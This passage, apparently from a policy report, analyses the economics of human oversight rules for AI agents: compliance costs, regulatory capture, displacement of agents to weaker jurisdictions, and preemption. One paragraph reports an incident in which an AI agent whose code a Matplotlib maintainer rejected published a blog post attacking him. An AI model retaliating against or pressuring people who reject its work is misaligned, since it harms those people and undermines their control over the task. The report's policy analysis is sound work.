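Compensation does little for someone who has died or whose private messages are already public, and a firm may be unable to pay it. Suppose an uninsured company with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in permanent harm. A $100,000 checkpoint that halves the risk would prevent $500,000 in expected harm a year but save the company only $2,500, because the company can lose only what it owns.

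The company would also have no accidents in 999 years out of 1,000, so a regulator watching outcomes would see no reason to act, and competitors would see a safe, cheaper firm. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules set in advance have an advantage over liability where firms could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued, and that liability has the advantage where firms know more than regulators about the risks. Both conditions can hold for the same agent, which is a reason to combine the two approaches, with outcome rules for its refunds and advance approval for deleting customer records.

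British officials have acknowledged that acting afterwards is not always enough. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November the four digital regulators urged developers of personal agents to approach them before launch. The regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

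For irreversible actions, review can be worthwhile even if the agent is far more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in 10,000 deletions, and a reviewer catches 40% of mistakes but wrongly blocks 2% of correct deletions. Review helps if a wrong deletion costs at least 500 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. That condition is easily met if losing a customer database costs $5 million and an hour's delay costs $100. If inattention cuts the catch rate to 1%, review is still worthwhile by this calculation, but 99 of every 100 wrong deletions go through. A law requiring a backup that the agent cannot reach would then protect customers better than one requiring review.

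## Whether oversight rules protect established firms

A rule that makes every firm supervise its AI agents stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones, but it can also keep new firms out. Which firms it protects depends largely on the kind of cost it creates. Documentation and audits cost about the same however much work a firm does, so they favor large firms. Human review of every action adds the same cost to each task an agent does, so it favors older businesses whose employees already do the work themselves.

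### Fixed costs and costs per task

Suppose three firms process refunds for online shops. A large AI company's agent handles 10 million refunds a year and a start-up's agent handles 100,000, each at a cost of 20 cents per refund. An older business pays employees to decide each refund, at a cost of $3 per refund. One possible rule would require any firm that uses agents to spend $400,000 a year on documentation and audits. Another would require such a firm to pay a person $1.50 to check each refund.

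| Cost per refund | No rule | Documentation and audits | Review of every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | $0.20 | $0.24 | $1.70 |
| AI start-up | $0.20 | $4.20 | $1.70 |
| Older business | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

Documentation and audits add 4 cents per refund for the large AI company and $4 for the start-up, making the start-up more expensive than the older business. The start-up would need to handle about 143,000 refunds a year to match the older business's costs. Mandatory review keeps the start-up's costs equal to the large AI company's, but it cuts their cost advantage over the older business from $2.80 to $1.30 per refund.

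Some kinds of human oversight are closer to a fixed cost. Having one person on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs $262,800 a year, whether the agent raises ten alerts or ten thousand. A rule that requires constant live monitoring could therefore hurt a start-up almost as much as one that requires audits.

### Why a firm might want a costly rule

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. If a rule costs ten million customers $1 each and earns five companies $2 million each, each company has far more reason to lobby than any customer does. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler got the idea that a compact group of producers organizes more easily than scattered consumers from Mancur Olson. People now call this theory regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese,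 in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. If the audit rule drove out start-ups and let the large AI company charge 10 cents more per refund without losing customers, the company would take in an extra $1 million a year and spend $400,000 on audits.

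Rules about labor can work the same way. In the 1960s a small coal company accused the miners' union and large mine owners of agreeing on wages that small mines could not afford. Higher wages added less to the cost of a ton of coal at the large mines, which used more machinery. A rule requiring human reviewers for AI agents would instead favor less automated firms, because it would add little to their costs and a lot to those of their automated rivals.

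These theories explain who could gain from a rule, but not whether the rule is worth having. According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler's most famous line is overstated. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

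### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Some of the best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. It imposed documentation and legal costs on companies but rarely requires a person to check individual decisions, so it is a better guide to the effects of audits than to the effects of mandatory human review.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to show ads, measure audiences and host videos. Throughout 2018 their software, posing as a user in France, visited more than 27,000 popular sites and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

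Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. There, vendor use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The recovery could mean that the harm to competition was brief, but sites may instead have returned to smaller vendors because they stopped fearing the law, as regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. The long-run figures are weaker evidence than the sudden drop in the first week because vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group.

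The study also suggests that a rule can favor large firms through their customers. A hospital that fears a fine may buy an AI agent from a famous developer even if a start-up's agent is just as easy to supervise. Sites with a small share of EU users cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, as do the largest fines under the EU AI Act.

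*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger and longer-lasting effect on new products. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, but the new apps that never launched might have become popular. The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

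The GDPR may not explain all of this. It covers any app with users in the EU, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison. The number of new apps also began to fall before the law took effect, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers knowing it was coming. They found a similar fall in Apple's store, but in 2017 Apple had started rejecting many apps built from commercial templates.

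Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore probably reduced the number of apps, though perhaps by less than the store data suggest. The survey may understate the effect because it reached only developers still in business.

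### Estimates of what the AI Act will cost

Estimates of compliance costs under the AI Act vary widely. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says that no reliable calculations existed because most of the Act did not yet apply. The Commission originally estimated in 2021 that a company with a high-risk system would pay at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. But a study that supported the Commission's 2021 assessment put the first-year cost for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. Much of the gap probably arises because the lower estimate assumes the company already follows standard business procedures.

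Companies' own estimates are closer to the higher figure. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organizations, which expected compliance to cost roughly €100,000 to €300,000 a year. Some also expected it to take up 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Companies in regulated fields such as medical devices felt better prepared than those in fields such as education, so experience with regulation is an advantage for established firms. These were predictions from a small group of companies that might gain from looser rules. The three researchers had ties to a German AI industry association, an AI testing company and the policy institute of an investment firm.

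About a quarter of German AI start-ups may face these costs, even if the Commission was right to assume that only 5–15% of AI applications are high-risk. For appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), researchers used AI models and human reviewers to classify German AI start-ups. They judged that 25.4% of the 559 they could classify had at least one high-risk product. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 5–15%, but the Commission was counting applications, not companies. The start-ups in the original sample had about four applications each, so if 7% of applications were high-risk and they were spread randomly, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one.

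Even so, the costs would be heavy for a typical start-up. Median funding in the study's risk groups ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million, so the 2021 estimate of first-year costs equals roughly 9% to 22% of the total a median company had raised. The institute found no sign that investors were treating high-risk start-ups differently, but its funding data came from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force.

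None of these figures separates human oversight from the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and cybersecurity. They also mostly cover companies that develop AI systems. An employer that uses a hiring agent would have the additional cost of paying its reviewers.

### Who supports oversight rules and who opposes them

The largest American railroads oppose the two-person crew rule, which suggests that not every oversight rule protects established firms. These railroads face little competition from new ones, and the rule keeps them from cutting wage costs. The rule mainly protects jobs. BLET, a union of train engineers and other train workers, celebrated the August 2026 court ruling that upheld it. The union also wants Congress to require both a certified engineer and a certified conductor, because it sees a difference between "protecting a number and protecting the qualified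 professionals who perform the work".

Doctors also have a professional interest in rules that reserve decisions for them. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the state's law on insurance denials. The law gives doctors more control but also protects patients.

Experience with older rules on medical supervision suggests that required supervision can raise a profession's income without a visible benefit to patients. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) compared American states that let nurse practitioners work more independently with states that restricted them. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3–16%, and the researchers found no evidence that they lowered infant mortality or malpractice premiums, though these are rough measures of a checkup's quality.

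Large technology companies have not always supported regulation, even though it could keep out start-ups. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that CCIA Europe, which represents many of these companies, called the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules necessary. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The year before, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed SB 1047, saying it would hurt start-ups. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the firm argued that start-ups would suffer indirectly if developers stopped releasing powerful models for others to build on.

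Groups that speak for small firms can have other interests. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the app developers' association ACT, says the group's members considered the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding. Niestadt reports that when the Commission asked for views on simplifying the Act, small firms mostly wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

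### What a supporter's interest can tell us

A rule requiring two-person train crews means more jobs for rail unions and higher wage bills for railroads, so each side would probably take the same position whether or not the second person prevents accidents. The National Taxpayers Union has less money at stake than either, but it campaigns for limited government and so has its own reasons to oppose the rule. Regulators need accident records, risk assessments and trials to find out whether the rule works.

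Knowing who gains from a rule can still help regulators see which parts of it to examine. If a cheaper safeguard would prevent the same harm, a supporter who rejects it may be protecting something other than safety. If Congress required two-person crews without the current rule's exceptions, a railroad would have to keep the second job even after proving it unnecessary.

A rule can protect established firms and still be worthwhile. If it prevents $5 million of harm a year but weaker competition costs customers $2 million, people are $3 million better off. They would be even better off if a different design prevented the same harm while letting new firms compete.

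### Making rules easier for newcomers to meet

The simplest remedy is to exempt small firms or ask less of them. The American crew rule is lighter for small railroads. The AI Act keeps its oversight duty for small firms but gives them simpler documentation, lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. In 2026 the EU extended some of this help to "small mid-caps", so companies no longer lose all support as soon as they outgrow the definition of a small or medium-sized business, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. But Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the simpler documentation and gentler penalties to save these companies only €2.5 million a year in total.

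Full exemptions give firms a reason to stay small. If the $400,000 audit rule applied only above 100,000 refunds a year, a firm's 100,001st refund would trigger a $400,000 audit. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that unusually many French firms stayed just below 50 employees, where many labor rules begin to apply. Headcount is an especially poor threshold for AI agents, because ten people could run agents that make millions of decisions. A threshold based on the number and stakes of those decisions would fit the risk better. Any exemption also creates a way to avoid oversight. For example, a large retailer could hand its refunds to an exempt contractor.

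Sharing tools can make the same standard less expensive to meet. If 100 start-ups split the $400,000 cost of the same documents, logs and tests, each would pay $4,000, or 4 cents per refund, the same as the large AI company pays. If they could share only half of the work, each would still pay $2.02 per refund.

Clear guidance is another shared tool, and small firms seem to need it most. In the Commission's survey of small and medium-sized companies, 30% named uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, while 12% named limited resources. But shared technical standards could suit the firms that need help least, because large companies have more staff to send to the committees that write them. Several of the providers that Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought the process favored large corporations.

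A regulator could also let any firm drop human review if it proves that its agent makes few enough mistakes. This would help a start-up with an accurate agent, but large firms can collect the evidence faster. A trial of 10,000 refunds would take the start-up about five weeks and the large AI company about nine hours. If the regulator required 37,500 error-free cases of a rare, high-stakes action that comes up in one task in 1,000, the large company would need less than four years and the start-up 375 years. Public test sets or tests run by licensed private regulators would reduce this disadvantage for common errors. For rare errors, a hard limit such as a spending cap enforced by a bank would be fairer to small firms, because it costs little to set up and doesn't require a long record.

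Such a test should also apply to the older business. If its employees get 3% of refunds wrong and the start-up's agent gets 1% wrong, a rule that tests only the agent protects the less accurate firm. Holding both to the same error limit would remove that protection but would require auditing thousands of businesses that have never used an AI agent.

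## How autonomy moves to places and categories with weaker rules

A firm that finds an oversight rule too expensive may be able to move its AI agent to a place or category the rule does not cover. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a weaker rule, by moving it, relabeling it or timing it. Displacement is a broader term for activity moving away from the setting a rule covers, whether or not anyone intended it. If enough activity moves, a rule can increase total harm even if it makes every firm it covers safer.

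### How much movement cancels a rule's benefit

Suppose firms use AI agents for 100 tasks, each with an expected harm of 2. A new oversight rule cuts that to 1 for every task that stays under it. Tasks that move to a setting with weaker rules have an expected harm of 4, perhaps because nobody there keeps logs or backups. If 30 tasks move, their expected harm is 120 and that of the other 70 is 70, so the total falls only from 200 to 190.

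If m tasks move, total harm is (100 − m) + 4m, or 100 + 3m. The rule therefore stops helping once more than 33 tasks move. That limit depends heavily on how dangerous the weaker setting is:

| Harm per task after moving | Total harm if 30 tasks move | Tasks that can move before the rule stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 100 |
| 3 | 160 | 50 |
| 4 | 190 | 33 |
| 6 | 250 | 20 |

A stricter rule can lead to more total harm than a milder one. If more careful review cut the harm per task to 0.5 but its cost drove away 45 tasks instead of 30, total harm would be 207.5.

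The regulator may not notice the problem. If 30 tasks leave and their harm moves with them, the harm in the regulator's own records will fall from 200 to 70. That looks like a 65% improvement, although total harm has fallen by only 5%.

### Driverless trucks in Texas

California barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads until April 28, 2026, while Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. Many truck developers based in California had to test in states such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* In May 2025, Aurora Innovation began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, and later added routes to El Paso and Phoenix.

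California's new rules allow heavy autonomous trucks but require a safety driver at first. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test the trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run them commercially. It must also prepare a structured case that the trucks and its operations are safe.

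California issued its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak AI in August. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to overturn the rules, arguing that the state had not properly studied their economic effects or the risk to other road users (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). Five trucks each making that roughly 440-mile round trip daily would need about seven and a half months to finish the first phase.

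California's ban moved the testing of self-driving trucks more than it moved freight. Goods bound for Los Angeles still had to travel on California roads, so human drivers kept carrying them. The testing exposed people on Texas roads to a new risk, but much of the testing might have happened there anyway, because Texas has long, busy freight routes. State rules still seem to matter to the industry. Trucking Dive reports that the industry's trade association names the South as a top area for expansion because of its state regulations.

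Even under Texas's weak rules, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat about two weeks after its launch because Paccar, which built the truck, asked for one. Texas has since tightened its rules with a 2025 law that requires companies to get state authorization before they run commercial vehicles without a driver.

### Why Doctronic chose Utah

Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions in a supervised trial, also considered regulation when it chose a state. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and that its officials were data-driven and collaborative. The sandbox accepts companies in any industry if their products lack a good path to approval under existing state law, and gives them custom rules for one to three years. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and co-founder Matt Pavelle noted that Texas and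 Wyoming have similar programs.

Doctronic picked Utah, which was willing to reduce doctors' review in stages rather than waive it from the start. Competition between such state programs could still weaken safeguards, because a state that insists on more review may lose the next company to a neighbor. But as in Revesz's argument, Utah has a reason to be careful, since its own residents bear most of the risk.

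### New York's hiring law

An employer can avoid a rule without moving any operations if the rule's scope depends on how the employer describes its own decisions. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish a summary of it and notify applicants.

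The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet that test: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgment.

Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that invites the ten applicants with the highest scores must publish an audit, but one that says it gives the score 45% of the weight and a recruiter's impression 55% does not. The law does not require human review, but employers can avoid the audit by claiming to have it, even if the recruiter's impression rarely changes the outcome.

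*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such tools, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might be withholding an audit. If a fifth of the 267 employers used covered tools, the 14 audits would mean that about 26% of those users complied. If only 5% used them, all of those users might have complied. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

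The search was also limited because the students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

Employers' replies suggest that the law's definition mattered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Its applicants in other cities therefore got neither human screening nor the law's protection.

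The city did little to challenge employers. According to DLA Piper, the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the test calls that the auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's highest court closed a similar gap for credit scores in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

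The CJEU rejected that division of labor in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that companies could circumvent the law if courts treated the score as only preparation. Applicants would also be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

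Such a decision is now lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must at least give the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

Regulators have begun to apply this test to what companies actually do. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. It barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court in Wiesbaden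 ruled in November that SCHUFA must explain the factors behind an individual score and their weights.

A company may still be able to avoid the rule through documentation. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* says that firms that want to avoid a determining role must demonstrate a broad assessment in which the score plays only a supporting part, and that documented human involvement may help. This would lead an honest bank to change how it decides, but others could change only their records and keep refusing nearly everyone with a low score.

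German courts are still working out when people are entitled to more detail about their SCHUFA credit scores. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four disputes over the scores back to Dresden for new hearings, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the right to more detail depends on whether a company based its decision decisively on the score.

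### Selling before the deadline

A rule that exempts products already in use gives buyers and sellers a reason to make deals before it takes effect. From 2007 the United States required new heavy truck engines to emit about 90% less soot. American dealers sold about 284,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007, partly because trucking companies had bought trucks with the older, cheaper engines before the rule took effect, and partly because the economy was slowing.

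The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that companies sell before its deadline. It is too early to tell how many developers will rush to qualify, because the deadline for agents used in hiring is still a year away. An earlier cutoff gives some reason to doubt that many will. The Act gave developers two extra years to meet its rules for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date. The high-risk exemption may be worth more to makers of products that rarely change.

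An exemption can also keep old products in use. American air pollution law set stricter limits for new power plants than for old ones. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found in 1993 that this led utilities to keep older plants running longer, although they detected no significant increase in emissions as a result.

### Agents outside the workplace

Most oversight rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover agents that individuals run for themselves. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's motives. An anonymous individual had set up the agent with OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer, and later said they had given it little supervision.

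Agents built on open-weight models are harder to control. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, so users can run it without the developer's approval prompts, and the developer cannot cut off their access. The AI Act covers open-source systems that are high-risk, but a regulator cannot easily recall a program that thousands of people have copied.

The Matplotlib case shows autonomy outside the rules, but probably not displacement, because there is no sign that a rule for businesses pushed the agent's owner to work alone. It would be displacement if employees switched to personal agents because their employer's approvals slowed them down.

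If an employer adds checkpoints to its own agents, the riskiest work may move to agents it cannot see. Something similar happened with messages at banks. American rules require brokerage firms to keep and supervise their employees' business communications, but many employees used WhatsApp and personal phones, including some of the supervisors who should have stopped the practice. JPMorgan paid regulators $200 million in December 2021, and dozens of other firms later paid penalties.

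### How large displacement has been

Pollution rules offer some of the best evidence on displacement. Under the American Clean Air Act, factories in counties with dirty air face stricter rules than those elsewhere. Becker and Henderson (2000) estimated that the stricter rules cut the number of new plants in polluting industries in those counties by 26–45%. Greenstone (2002) estimated that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties under lighter rules.

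Such comparisons can exaggerate movement. If two counties each have 100 jobs and ten move from one to the other, the gap between them becomes 20 jobs, twice the number that moved. The comparisons also do not distinguish jobs that moved from jobs that disappeared.

Movement abroad seems to have been smaller. Hanna (2010) estimated that the Act led affected American multinationals to raise their foreign output by 9%. Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that emissions of major air pollutants from American factories fell by about 60% from 1990 to 2008 even though production grew. Most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly, mainly because regulation became stricter, so many companies evidently stayed and complied.

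Money moves more easily than factories. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that when regulators required British banks to hold more capital, the banks cut lending, and branches of foreign banks that did not face those requirements replaced about a third of it. Because that figure is a share of the lost lending rather than all lending, it does not match the 33-task limit in the example.

Nonbank lenders' share of new American mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) attributed about 60% of that growth to heavier regulation of banks, which implies that regulation moved around 12 of every 100 new mortgages to them. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) found that some kinds of stricter regulation at home led banks to lend to riskier borrowers abroad, which supports the assumption that an activity can become more dangerous after it moves.

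AI agents can probably move between countries about as easily as loans, and more easily than factories, since a developer can switch an agent to a foreign server in an afternoon. Having existing operations elsewhere may also make moving easier. In a study of California's carbon market, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) found that companies short of money shifted emissions to plants they already had in other states, while companies with easier access to money did not. A multinational that uses agents may already have offices and customers in places with different rules.

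However, moving a server doesn't help a firm avoid a rule that depends on where the customer is. Firms are therefore likely to relocate work such as writing code, which they can do anywhere, more than work such as driving a truck to Los Angeles. Relabeling an agent to put it in a category with weaker rules could be a bigger problem, because it costs even less than moving a server and lets the firm keep all its customers. The pollution and banking studies do not measure how often firms would relabel AI agents.

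### When firms stay

A valuable market can lead companies to accept strict rules. Aurora and Kodiak already had business in Texas, but both sought permits in California, where each must complete a million test miles before applying to operate commercially. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

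Firms with less to lose from leaving a strictly regulated market may leave it, while a firm that finds the market valuable can comply there and still seek weaker rules everywhere else. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, the Los Angeles Times blocked readers in the EU instead of adapting its website immediately. Facebook stayed, but shortly before the law took effect it decided to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary to its American company, which limited how many people the law would protect.

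### Rules that are harder to escape

It is harder to avoid a rule by relabeling a system if the rule's scope depends on the system's purpose. *Null Compliance* suggests that New York should cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. New York could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a statement naming the tool and explaining why the law does not apply. The AI Act already requires something similar from providers that exempt their systems as low-risk. These filings would give New York the count it lacks of employers that use hiring tools.

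Where the scope still depends on human judgment, inspectors can test it. They could give recruiters fictional applications and randomly change the software's scores. If recruiters reject 90% of strong applications with a falsely low score but 15% of the same applications with a correct score, the software is largely making the decision. Signed records of human involvement would not change that result. The test would also not penalize a bank or employer whose staff agree with the software for good reasons of their own.

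Companies gain less by moving abroad when the rules depend on where the affected people are. The AI Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the provider is elsewhere, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. An American company that ranks applicants for a job in Berlin cannot escape the Act by running its system on a server in Texas. Enforcement is harder if the company has no assets in Europe to seize. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million. Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

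Rules can cover agents that individuals run by requiring a check on the action itself. EU banks, for example, must verify many online payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, whatever software prepared the payment. This can stop an unsupervised personal agent as well as a company's agent, if the agent cannot supply both proofs itself. A password and an emailed code would not stop an agent that has the password and can read the inbox.

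An end date limits the damage from exempting older systems. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks run on exempt systems and each cause 2 units of harm a year, while the other 40 each cause 1. Total harm over ten years is 1,600. If the exemption ends after three years and the older systems then comply, cutting their harm to 1 per task, the total falls to 1,180. Regulators could also let existing customers keep an exempt system but forbid new sales.

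### What strict places can learn from lenient ones

Places with lenient rules can produce evidence that stricter places lack. In 1932 the American Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. His argument is somewhat persuasive for driverless trucks. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so driverless trucks would need to cover about 176 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. The 500,000 miles California requires per phase are far too few to show this, but years of commercial driving in Texas could help.

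The evidence has to be comparable and public. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain automated-vehicle crashes in every state, so California can examine crashes in Texas. But experience on flat highways is a poor guide to the steep mountain pass between Fresno and Los Angeles. Utah's trial also produces public results, although the company's own doctors supplied the early ones.

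Relabeling a tool to avoid an oversight rule usually produces no evidence about how the tool performs with and without human review. When a New York employer decides that its hiring tool falls outside the law, applicants bear the risk and other cities learn nothing from it. A government that relaxes an oversight rule could therefore require the exempt firms to report their error rates with and without human review, and to let independent researchers check the records.

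## National uniformity and agreements between states

A national oversight rule leaves a firm fewer places to move its AI agents than a state rule does, and an agreement between countries leaves fewer still. But a wider rule needs more governments or legislators to agree, and they may agree only on a weak standard. If that standard overrides stricter local rules, people covered by those rules lose protection.

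### Minimums and overrides

Suppose firms use AI agents for 100 tasks, half of them in states that require human review. Each task has an expected harm of 1 with review and 2 without it. If ten tasks move to other states to escape the requirement, 40 have review and 60 do not, so total harm is 160. Congress could then pass a strict national rule that brings the harm to 1 per task, for a total of 100, or a mild one that brings it to 1.7 per task, for a total of 170.

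| Rules in force | Total harm |
|---|---|
| State rules only | 160 |
| Strict national rule | 100 |
| Mild national rule, with stricter state rules allowed | 142 |
| Mild national rule that overrides state rules | 170 |

The mild national rule helps if states may add to it. If it overrides state rules, it leads to more harm than having no national rule, and would be an improvement only if it cut harm below 1.6 per task.

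Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules. Companies often want it because following one rule is cheaper than following fifty. This benefits start-ups especially, but preemption also stops states from testing stricter rules, and only Congress can then raise the standard.

State limits on AI insurance denials already have a gap of this kind because they generally do not cover health plans in which the employer pays workers' claims itself. Federal regulations require these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a medical denial, but not before the first denial. California's limit requires a clinician to make that first denial.

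### Overriding state laws on train crews

In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried to "negatively preempt" state laws on minimum train crew sizes, which would have removed the states' minimums without setting a national one. The Eleventh Circuit recounts that the attempt failed in court in 2021, partly because the agency had given "no safety or economic justification for preemption". Because the ruling faulted the agency's reasoning, it does not prevent the agency from trying again with a better explanation, or Congress from overriding the state laws itself.

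The FRA expects its 2024 rule to override state crew laws too, but this time it would replace them with a national two-person minimum. A state that allowed no exceptions would still lose some protection, because the federal rule lets railroads seek approval for one-person crews.

Under federal railroad law, states can generally regulate a safety issue until the federal government does. If the Trump administration repeals the crew rule, as the largest railroads have asked, state crew laws could apply again. To block them, the FRA would need a better justification than it gave in 2019.

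### The executive branch and state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. It would have suspended many human-review requirements without replacing them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order called for a uniform national framework that placed few burdens on companies, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. In it, Trump also directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

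The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. States might still weaken their own human-review rules to avoid a lawsuit or keep the money.

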